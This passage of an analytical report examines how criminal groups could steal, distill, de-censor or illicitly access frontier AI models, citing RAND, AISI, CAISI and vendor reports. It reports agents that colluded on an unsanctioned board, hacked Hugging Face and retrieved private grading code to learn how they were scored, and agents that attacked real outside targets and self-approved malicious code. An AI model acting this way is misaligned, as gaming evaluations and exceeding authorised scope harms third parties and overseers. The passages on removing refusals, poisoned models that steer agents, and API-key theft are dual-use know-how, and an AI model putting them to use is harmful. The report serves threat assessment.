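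Criminals also know how to find employees who will sell access. In *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives*, a TechNadu interview about insiders in ransomware, a researcher describes corrupt phone-company staff who sell customers' browsing data. An engineer with access to frontier weights is probably harder to bribe because they have a large salary to lose. If two people must approve access, a gang might also have to bribe or deceive the second. Any employee the gang approaches may report it. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malware. The employee told the company, and the FBI arrested the man.

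A supplier may be easier to attack than the developer. RAND estimated that syndicates would have a 60–80% chance of success through the services, equipment or outside software that a company uses, but only 20–40% through vendors that hold its information. Anthropic expects attackers to have more possible ways in as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. If more than one provider held the weights, a gang could target the least secure one.

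Stealing a model's weights would mean copying a large amount of data out of the developer's network. Ransomware groups do this routinely, but mostly to victims with weaker security. Azazel, the affiliate who cheated The Gentlemen, stored several terabytes of stolen data. If a model's weights filled two terabytes, copying them at 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a home internet connection, would take 44 hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, it would take about six months, and the thieves would have to go unnoticed all that time or find a way around the limit.

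Money is a smaller obstacle. RAND assumes a syndicate has $1 million for one operation, which is less than a fifth of the chip rent for even a modest training run. Cl0p's spending on exploits suggests that a large group could pay for a serious attempt. But the group could use the same people and exploits to attack many ordinary companies instead, with a much better chance of being paid.

### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

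People with legitimate access caused the best-known leaks of model weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. According to RAND, these are one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

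Neither leak is good evidence that criminals could break into a developer's systems, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. The advantage of having the leaked weights also didn't last long, since Meta let anyone download a better model, Llama 2, four months after the LLaMA leak.

More recently, outsiders gained access to a restricted model without getting its weights. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor,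 an AI training startup. The members reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told news outlets, including The Next Web, that it had no evidence the access went beyond one vendor's systems.

Anthropic's August report describes what is probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling companies, which produce and grade training examples, used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any model weights or customer data.

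Anthropic could end the access because nobody outside the company had the weights. But two weeks is long enough to carry out a ransomware attack, so even temporary access to a restricted model could be valuable to criminals.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) reported finding no malicious activity on Mythos or its sister model, Fable; the attackers in its cases had used other Claude models. But the company can't see activity on a copy running on someone else's machines, so its finding doesn't rule out a secret theft. A thief who wanted a ransom or a buyer would have to tell somebody, so that kind of theft is somewhat less likely to have stayed secret.

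### Could AI agents help with a theft?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

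The break-in is relevant to theft because Hugging Face stores models for thousands of developers, which makes it an attractive target. Most of those models are free to download, so criminals would gain more from stealing the private ones or from tampering with a model that many companies use. The agents also had far more computing power than a ransomware group would be likely to give its own.

A smaller incident that month was closer to what stealing weights would require. According to OpenAI, five of its agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, then retrieved private grading code. Code is much smaller than a model's weights and probably less well guarded, and the agents had started from inside an OpenAI test. Still, they reached restricted files at a leading developer, so developers have to worry about their own agents as well as their employees.

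AISI has seen agents try to attack software suppliers. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change.

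Ten of 122 runs is about 8%. That figure doesn't measure how often a criminal would succeed, because AISI hadn't asked the agents to attack those targets. But an agent that can repeat such attempts cheaply could partly make up for a gang's small staff by trying hundreds of suppliers while people concentrated on the few it broke into. Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions. It is a closed model, and a gang would struggle to get a copy without safeguards.

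### What would criminals do with stolen weights?

Ransomware groups usually encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. This would probably work badly against an AI developer, which presumably has other copies of its weights and could keep running the model. A threat to publish the weights would be more serious, because anyone could then use the model. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power could afford a huge ransom.

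But the company would have to believe that the thieves would delete every copy, and victims have become much less willing to pay for that promise. The theft would probably attract far more attention from governments than an ordinary ransomware attack. After the ransomware group DarkSide caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, it announced within about a week that it was closing, and the FBI recovered more than half of the ransom. A group with a profitable business might decide not to risk it by stealing a frontier model.

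Selling the weights to another AI company or a state makes more sense. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's study, explains that weights combine the results of many costly steps in training. A buyer with its own researchers could study the model, adapt it and use it to train others, and would have the computers to run it. A ransomware group might therefore earn more by stealing weights for a client than by using the model itself, though a state that can hire such a group may have better hackers of its own.

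Such a buyer might prefer the developer's research methods, which are also easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a useful idea can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights have to be copied out as a very large file. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees. A ransomware group that can't train models would have little use for these methods, but it could sell them.

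A group that used the weights itself would have private control of a frontier model, if it had the expensive machines needed to run one. The advantage probably wouldn't last, because open-weight models are at most about seven months behind. A group that needed four months to steal a newly released model would have at most about three months before it could download an equally good one for free. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report thinks the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5 in August. If so, there would have been little point in stealing Mythos 5 for private use.

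An unreleased model could give a thief a longer lead than a released one. Anthropic has an internal model it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic expects model weights to become more tempting to steal as stricter customer checks and better monitoring make closed models harder to misuse, because a copy without those restrictions becomes more valuable. This argument is convincing for states and rival developers that want the best model, but weaker for ransomware groups, which can use an open-weight model instead. Those groups would have much more reason to attempt a theft if open-weight models weren't good enough for their attacks.

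### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies only the skills that a model's answers demonstrate. RAND estimated in 2024 that a criminal syndicate had a 20–40% chance of making useful progress this way, and no more than a 20% chance of extracting the weights from a model's outputs. It warned that both methods could change very quickly.

Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if someone collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves at work such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript cost $1, the set would cost $10,000, which many affiliates could afford. They would find it harder to keep their accounts open and choose useful tasks, and they would then have to train a model on the transcripts and test whether it had improved.

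The companies that developers have accused of distillation are much better equipped than criminal groups. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* mentions Anthropic's claim that several Chinese developers had tried to copy its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, alleging that they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its records, so the figures remain an allegation. But they give some idea of how much effort a developer might consider worthwhile.

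An AI company can get much more value from those exchanges than a gang can. It already has a strong model, engineers experienced in training models, and enough chips to try several versions, and it can sell the improved model to millions of customers. A ransomware group would have to acquire most of those resources just to improve a model at a few kinds of task. The closed model would also refuse many harmful requests, so the group would mostly collect examples of ordinary programming and computer administration. These could help with an attack, but an open-weight model may already do such work well enough.

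Criminals could benefit from distillation without doing any themselves. All three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude publish open-weight models. If they did distill it, anyone who downloads their models gets some of Claude's abilities for free. It's unclear how much of the models' performance came from distillation, since the companies also do a lot of their own research.

Developers are trying to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites many of the comments the main model makes between actions. When Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology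 were mixed. The company described the defences as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them, and in mid-July it was applying them only to Fable 5.

These measures are less likely to stop a small project. A group that wanted a model to write better negotiation messages might need only a thousand good examples, few enough to collect without attracting much attention.

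## What can criminals do with models anyone can download?

The best downloadable models can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended company network on their own, and can turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. They are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A group can remove a downloadable model's refusals for a few thousand dollars and run it privately for perhaps $17,000 to $23,000 a month. Making the model better at hacking is much harder, but criminals may not need to do that because developers keep publishing better models.

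### How far behind are they?

AISI measured the gap with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or taking software apart. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed them by five months.

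The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. The attack targets a network of about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. AISI doesn't know whether the models stalled because a step was too difficult or because they couldn't sustain a long task. It also treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

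Both gaps were smaller than in 2025, when AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. It solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while the closed model GPT-5.5 solved about 70%.

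In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

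An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts may be good enough for a group like The Gentlemen, who claimed to have thousands of exploited devices they hadn't yet used. If the agent failed on one network, the group could try the next, though each failure might alert a victim.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up?

When AISI published its results in July, it couldn't say whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. At the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which by some measures matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced that model.

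*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests done for Anthropic, which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in these tests the model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview did so in 56.

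That difference is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. The test has only 41 flaws, so the 50 successes must include repeats. If the model had ten attempts at each flaw, all 50 successes could have come from as few as five flaws.

Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 completed 4% of them and Mythos Preview 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed none.

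In another test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These researchers knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, but many affiliates lack those skills.

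CAISI's own assessment makes GLM-5.3 sound less impressive. It put the model about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American models. On ExploitGym, a harder test, it scored 9%, compared with 44% for the best American model.

The two assessments are compatible. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best American models it had tested by September. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, but the best closed models had improved in the meantime. The scoring also differed, as CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits, while Anthropic counted only complete ones.

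Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, show a similar gap with the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, but it scored only 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, gaining much more from the extra four hours. The claim that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 seems true of finding flaws but not of exploiting them.

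### What do the tests leave out?

Each test covers only part of an attack.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | One self-contained problem | Use a particular hacking skill | Combining skills over a long attack |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network | Complete up to 32 steps | Defenders, security software and any cost for setting off alarms |
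| ExploitBench | A known browser flaw and the developer's fix | Build the most powerful exploit it can | Finding the flaw, and using the exploit on a victim |
| CyberGym | The source code of a program with a flaw | Trigger the flaw | Turning the flaw into an attack |

The Last Ones starts the attacker inside the network, which matters little because a group can buy that access for a few hundred dollars. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Ransomware groups put a lot of effort into disabling security software, and a model that ignores alarms might do well in the simulation but be detected in a real company. The designers also built a route for the attacker to find, and a real network may not have one.

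ExploitBench is less relevant to ransomware than its prominence suggests, because groups usually get in with stolen passwords or through outdated devices, and few of them need a new browser exploit. Skill at building exploits could still help them, since many customers take weeks to install fixes for office network equipment. A group that could build an exploit within hours of a fix's release would have many more victims to choose from.

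People also have to check the possible flaws a model finds. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the CyberGym researchers started with 759 crashes and, after checking by hand, confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. A group with nobody able to do that checking might waste a lot of time.

Some of the scores may also reflect memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, recalling the program's original code had helped the model. It might therefore do worse on a company's private software. But criminals often attack widely used programs too, and the model's memory of that code could help them.

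Irregular also gave the model 13 longer scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to achieve similar results, in December 2025, about eight months earlier. These results, like those from AISI's simulated network, suggest that open-weight models are further behind closed models in long attacks than in short tasks.

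None of these tests covers the other parts of a ransom operation, such as choosing a victim who will pay, judging what stolen files are worth, negotiating the ransom and laundering it. Models may be good at some of these tasks, but a high hacking score isn't evidence that they are.

The tests can also underestimate what a group could do. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, and it tested them working alone, whereas an affiliate could step in whenever a model got stuck.

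Evidence from real attacks is limited so far. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

### Why don't the safeguards last?

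*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) explains why refusals are so fragile. In the 13 open-weight chat models studied, refusing depended largely on a single feature of each model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the models rarely refused, but their other abilities barely changed. Refusal training had taught the models to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

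Anthropic altered the weights of GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused only 2 to 12%, and its scores on science questions didn't fall. The work took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic thinks an experienced team could do it in 600 chip-hours, for about $1,200. At late-November chip rental prices, the two figures would be closer to $6,500 and $1,800, still very little for a ransomware group. Most people wouldn't have to pay anything, because altered versions appeared online within days of the model's release.

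Criminals can often use a downloaded model without altering its weights. Anthropic tried three simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated setting, and the model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. Only the method that reached 100% involved altering the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that none of the three worked on Claude with its safeguards on, partly because customers of a closed model can't change its weights.

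Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments and customers distrust open-weight models, as Vonk points out. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten long exploit-building tasks, which looked like ordinary security research. Irregular also used the official version of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

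Security professionals need help with many of the same technical tasks as attackers, so a developer can't make a model refuse all of those tasks without making it much less useful. Refusals may therefore hinder a criminal more in writing a threatening letter than in breaking into a network.

This also affects how to interpret the four-to-seven-month gap. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models when it measured their abilities, so it compared GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 with versions that most customers can't use. A slightly weaker model that always helps could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that stops halfway through an attack.

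### How many uncensored models are there?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted over 6,500 uncensored models that July. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 on the same platform.

Lin and colleagues couldn't install and question hundreds of thousands of models, so they looked at how models were related. Developers often make a new model by adapting or combining older ones, and they usually say which models and training data they used. If someone fine-tunes an uncensored model on a collection of harmful answers, the new model is probably uncensored too. The researchers mapped these connections among 17,104 models, labelled about 1,200 known uncensored models and 171 sets of training data, and trained a program to classify the rest.

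The researchers checked a random sample of 84 models that the program had identified as uncensored, and all of them were, so the program is probably wrong about fewer than about 4% of the models it identifies. The check doesn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

The total is higher than Transformer's, probably because Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose model that many developers use as a starting point for their own, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

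The researchers also examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. Some offered hacking help or malicious code, while others offered sexual role-play or unrestricted chat. On three criminal forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, for much the same purposes. Experienced members were showing newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid chatbots for criminals.

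Thirty-two listings is a small number, and counting the thousands of models overstates how much choice a ransomware group has. An uncensored model doesn't refuse requests, but it may not be capable enough to carry them out. Many of the models in the study were small and are now years out of date. A group that wants an agent to attack a network needs one of the few strong models, and removing an old model's refusals won't make it as capable as GLM-5.3.

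### Can criminals trust what they download?

In November 2026, the security site malspark found five uncensored models on Hugging Face that had been set up to infect their users' computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two of the models came with hidden malware that could steal passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and record what the user typed. The other three were designed to make AI agents fetch and run a harmful program.

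The number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads. Loading the models did no harm unless the user also ran a command that the model suggested or gave an agent permission to run commands. Many people had also downloaded the first two models before their creator added the instructions that made the trap work.

Names such as "cyber-uncensored" suggest that the creator of three of the models wanted to attract people interested in hacking. Those people could include criminals, who store passwords and cryptocurrency on their computers and are unlikely to call the police. Many would-be victims were probably hobbyists or security researchers.

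Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public models on the platform, so five is a tiny share. But it looked for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in the files that come with a model, and this kind of scan wouldn't detect a model trained to behave badly in rare situations. A ransomware group that plans to give a model access to its servers and victims' data has good reason to start from the developer's official weights. If it has the resources, it may prefer to remove the refusals itself.

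### Could criminals make a model better at hacking?

Removing a model's refusals lets a group use the abilities the model already has. To add new ones, the group would have to fine-tune the model on good examples or train it by trial and error, and trial and error is especially demanding.

Fine-tuning alone can make a model much better at exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, with no new pretraining. In the company's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54%. Z.ai had set out to improve coding and the ability to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended.

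A gang would struggle to repeat Z.ai's training process. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. Other agents checked that each task was solvable and graded the results. The company tested whether each grader could tell a correct solution from an unfinished one. It also had to stop the model from using tricks to earn high grades without doing the work.

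A criminal group with a programmer who understood training could copy some of this on a small scale, and a capable open-weight model could do part of the work. The resulting agent might be better at one routine job, such as searching a particular kind of business network, rather than better at hacking in general.

A busy ransomware service has one advantage over an AI developer, its experience of real attacks. Records of what affiliates did, and whether it worked, could be valuable training data. But the records would have to be complete enough to learn from, and most groups probably don't keep records that complete. Affiliates might also object to an operator keeping them, because the records could be used as evidence against them and to train a model that replaces them.

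The evidence that criminals want to use these models is stronger than the evidence that they have improved them. Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker could fine-tune the model for specific targets, but he was not reporting that anyone had done it. The April 2025 forum advertisement seeking someone to train AI for break-ins shows that at least one criminal was interested.

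Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that much of the AI-made malware and many of the exploits found in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals couldn't yet use AI on as large a scale as they wanted. He said this before GLM-5.3 existed, but criminals with a better model still need somebody who can tell good work from bad.

Waiting for a better model is also a cheap alternative to fine-tuning. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about ten weeks, and each was better at hacking than the one before. A group that spent those weeks fine-tuning GLM-5.2 could easily have ended up with a worse model than the free GLM-5.3. Fine-tuning makes more sense for jobs that developers don't work on, such as imitating the style of a successful negotiator.

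### What does it cost to run a model privately?

Running a downloaded model mainly requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with 320 billion parameters takes up 320 GB. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so compressing the weights this much doesn't seem to hurt performance much.

GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, and the full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. The full model uses only 40 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but the machine running it still has to hold all 753 billion.

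Eight H100 chips have 640 GB of memory between them, enough for the Flash model with plenty left over for the text it is working on. At $2.95 an hour for each chip, a 30-day month costs:

8 chips × 720 hours × $2.95 = about $17,000

At $2 an hour, the price would be about $11,500. The full model needs a larger machine. Eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total, and each chip costs $4 an hour under the table's assumptions.

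| Model | Memory for the weights | Suitable machine | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 9 billion parameters | 9 GB | A good gaming PC | None |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 GB | Eight H100s | $17,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 GB | Eight H200s | $23,000 |

Even the largest of these bills is less than half the median ransom that Chainalysis traced in 2025. An affiliate working alone might find that expensive, but could rent the H100s for a week for about $4,000. Someone also has to set up the model and keep it running, which a competent server administrator could probably learn to do.

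Eight chips are much easier to find than the thousand needed for pretraining, though the 2026 shortage affected small customers too. A group could also buy a machine with eight new H100s. The asking price is about $324,000, the same as 19 months' rent, not counting electricity, and the police could seize the machine.

Renting a whole machine is poor value for a group that uses the model only occasionally. At Z.ai's own prices, the same $23,000 would pay for about 500 of AISI's long simulated attacks with GLM-5.2. A group that ran 50 attacks a month on a rented machine would pay about $460 for each, ten times as much as on Z.ai's service. The extra money would mostly buy privacy, and even then the company renting out the chips would know which account had paid for them.

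## How do criminals get access to commercial AI services?

Most criminals who use AI use the same commercial products as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly adopted mainstream tools rather than ones made for crime, and they cite an earlier study of 160 forum threads that had a similar result. A criminal can open an account under a false name, take over a stranger's account, or buy access from a reseller, often for much less than the official price.

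### Accounts under false names

Free trials attract a lot of fake customers. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login company Okta, describes an AI video service that received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. Many of the people behind the fake accounts probably weren't planning to attack anyone. The most common email provider was Chinese, and people in China often can't buy American AI services directly.

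Some AI developers now check users' identities. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market by the security company Rapid7, reports that criminals already sell ways to get past similar checks at other companies, including altered documents, fake selfies and live face swaps. It isn't clear how well these methods work against AI developers' checks.

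Someone with an account still has to get the model to help. Attackers often present an intrusion as authorised security testing, and this sometimes works.

### Stolen logins and keys

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid account. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the service at the owner's expense. Thieves can also use stolen session tokens, which keep a browser logged in, to get into accounts.

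Criminals collect session tokens and API keys with infostealers, a type of malware that copies login details from infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a batch of stolen data that a seller gave away on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The data came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. About 7% of the machines had session tokens for Anthropic, and 164 of those 561 tokens hadn't expired. The batch also contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services.

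That is only about one working key for every 245 machines. Okta's statement that most of the machines had AI-related tokens is a little misleading, because Okta counted general Google logins, which give access to email and many other services. But this was a free sample, and sellers presumably keep their most valuable data for paying customers.

Software developers are better targets because they often keep API keys in unprotected files. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that some infostealers now look for the files where coding assistants store keys. The extortion group TeamPCP tampered with tools that developers install, and collected more than 300 GB of data, including AI keys. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports that TeamPCP made money from its stolen access by working with ransomware affiliates.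 TeamPCP also sells logins for AI tools to other criminal groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A ransomware group can therefore buy AI access much as it buys access to a victim's network.

Thieves can start using a key almost immediately. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated cases in which criminals found exposed keys and connected them to a resale service within minutes. The criminals ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Okta mentions other bills of $600,000 and $25,000. IBM's *LLMjacking* reports that one small startup's costs went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. At late-November prices, $82,000 would rent a machine with eight H100 chips for almost five months.

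These cases probably became known because the bills were very large, so the typical loss may be much smaller. Large bills are possible because many providers set no spending limit by default and charge customers only at the end of a billing period. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of getting the money back.

Criminals can break into a company's cloud account and use AI services at the company's expense, even if the company doesn't use AI itself. In one case that Mitchell describes, an intruder switched on the AI services in a victim's account and asked the cloud provider for more chips.

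### How FulcrumSec used a victim's key

FulcrumSec, an extortion group that steals data without encrypting it, broke into the technology company Avnet in October 2025 and took about 1.3 terabytes of compressed data. It then gave a detailed report on the theft to vx-underground, an X account that covers malware. The group claimed it had used an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet to have ChatGPT summarise the data at Avnet's expense, according to *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026).

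FulcrumSec seeks publicity, so it may have exaggerated, but its claim is consistent with the group's usual methods. GuidePoint Security found that FulcrumSec enters victims' systems with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, then searches their source code, settings and logs for more credentials. A group that does this routinely will sometimes find keys to AI services.

Using Avnet's key would have saved the group money and made its traffic look like a legitimate customer's, because OpenAI would have seen Avnet's account processing Avnet's data. But OpenAI might have kept a record of what was sent, which could help investigators work out which files the group had read.

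FulcrumSec has since used AI to strengthen its position in negotiations. In one case, it gave a victim a step-by-step explanation of how to link customers' identities across several databases. GuidePoint Security thinks a language model did the analysis, because the databases were too complicated for the group to have understood so quickly. GuidePoint couldn't identify the model, so the case doesn't show that the group used another stolen key.

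In June 2026 the group said it had stolen 700,717 files from the drug company Novo Nordisk and initially demanded $25 million. It told a news site that a team of AI agents had studied the company's private drug-discovery models. Work on that scale can require heavy AI use, so a key billed to someone else is especially useful to groups that steal data in bulk.

### How resellers work

A reseller collects many accounts and gives each customer a separate key. The customer's request goes to the reseller's server, which forwards it through one of the accounts and sends back the answer. If the developer closes that account, the server can switch to another. Some resellers offer models from many developers through the same connection.

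Unit 42 calls these resellers transfer stations and says they can handle tens of millions of requests a day. Many of the customers are ordinary programmers who want a discount. Their traffic could make it harder for an AI developer to notice a criminal using the same reseller.

A service called Poison Claude charged 5 to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. Its operators said they used the free credits that come with new cloud accounts, such as the $100 that Amazon was offering. They accidentally left open a page that showed 881 users, 872 of them active. The page included no definition of "active", but the definition was probably broad, since 99% of users met it.

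If each of the 872 users used $100 worth of AI a month at official prices, the operators would need 872 new accounts every month, assuming each account came with one $100 credit. They would take in only $4,360 to $13,080. One stolen key with no spending limit could supply as much AI as thousands of these accounts, which helps explain why resellers want stolen keys.

Other resellers charge more. A site called silver.inc sold hijacked access to over 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Another seller, Ecomagent, said its discounts came from credits that AI companies give to startups. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds that some resellers split one subscription among several customers or open accounts with stolen cards.

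Mitchell reports Google's finding that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Demand has probably grown, but developers may also have become better at closing stolen accounts, which would make working ones scarcer.

Buyers often don't get what they paid for. A reseller can advertise a frontier model but send requests to a cheaper one, and the customer may not notice. Okta dealt with a seller who charged $40 for an account and falsely claimed it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

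### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

Criminals also sell AI under their own brands. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised as having no restrictions, attracted so much attention that its creator shut it down in August 2023. FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 and cost a few hundred dollars a month. Its customers used it mainly to write scam messages and design fake websites.

The names WormGPT and FraudGPT were still in use in 2026, but the products had changed. Rapid7 found that recent versions of WormGPT share no code with the original. Many are wrappers, which add their own instructions to a customer's request and pass it to a public model such as Grok or Mixtral. FraudGPT now works in a similar way. Sellers keep using the old names because buyers recognise them.

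Dozens of criminal AI brands can depend on the same few models. Hughes and colleagues summarise 2023 research by Lin and co-authors, who examined 212 criminal AI services and found only eight underlying services behind them. Lin's team gained access and used at least some of the services to produce basic malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites.

The market in 2026 is still unreliable. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands, such as DarkGPT and WolfGPT, as short-lived interfaces to public models, and some are scams. Prices range from a few dozen dollars for a cheap membership to thousands for the most expensive systems. Rapid7 doesn't say how many services it tested, so its survey is better evidence of what sellers offer than of how often the products work.

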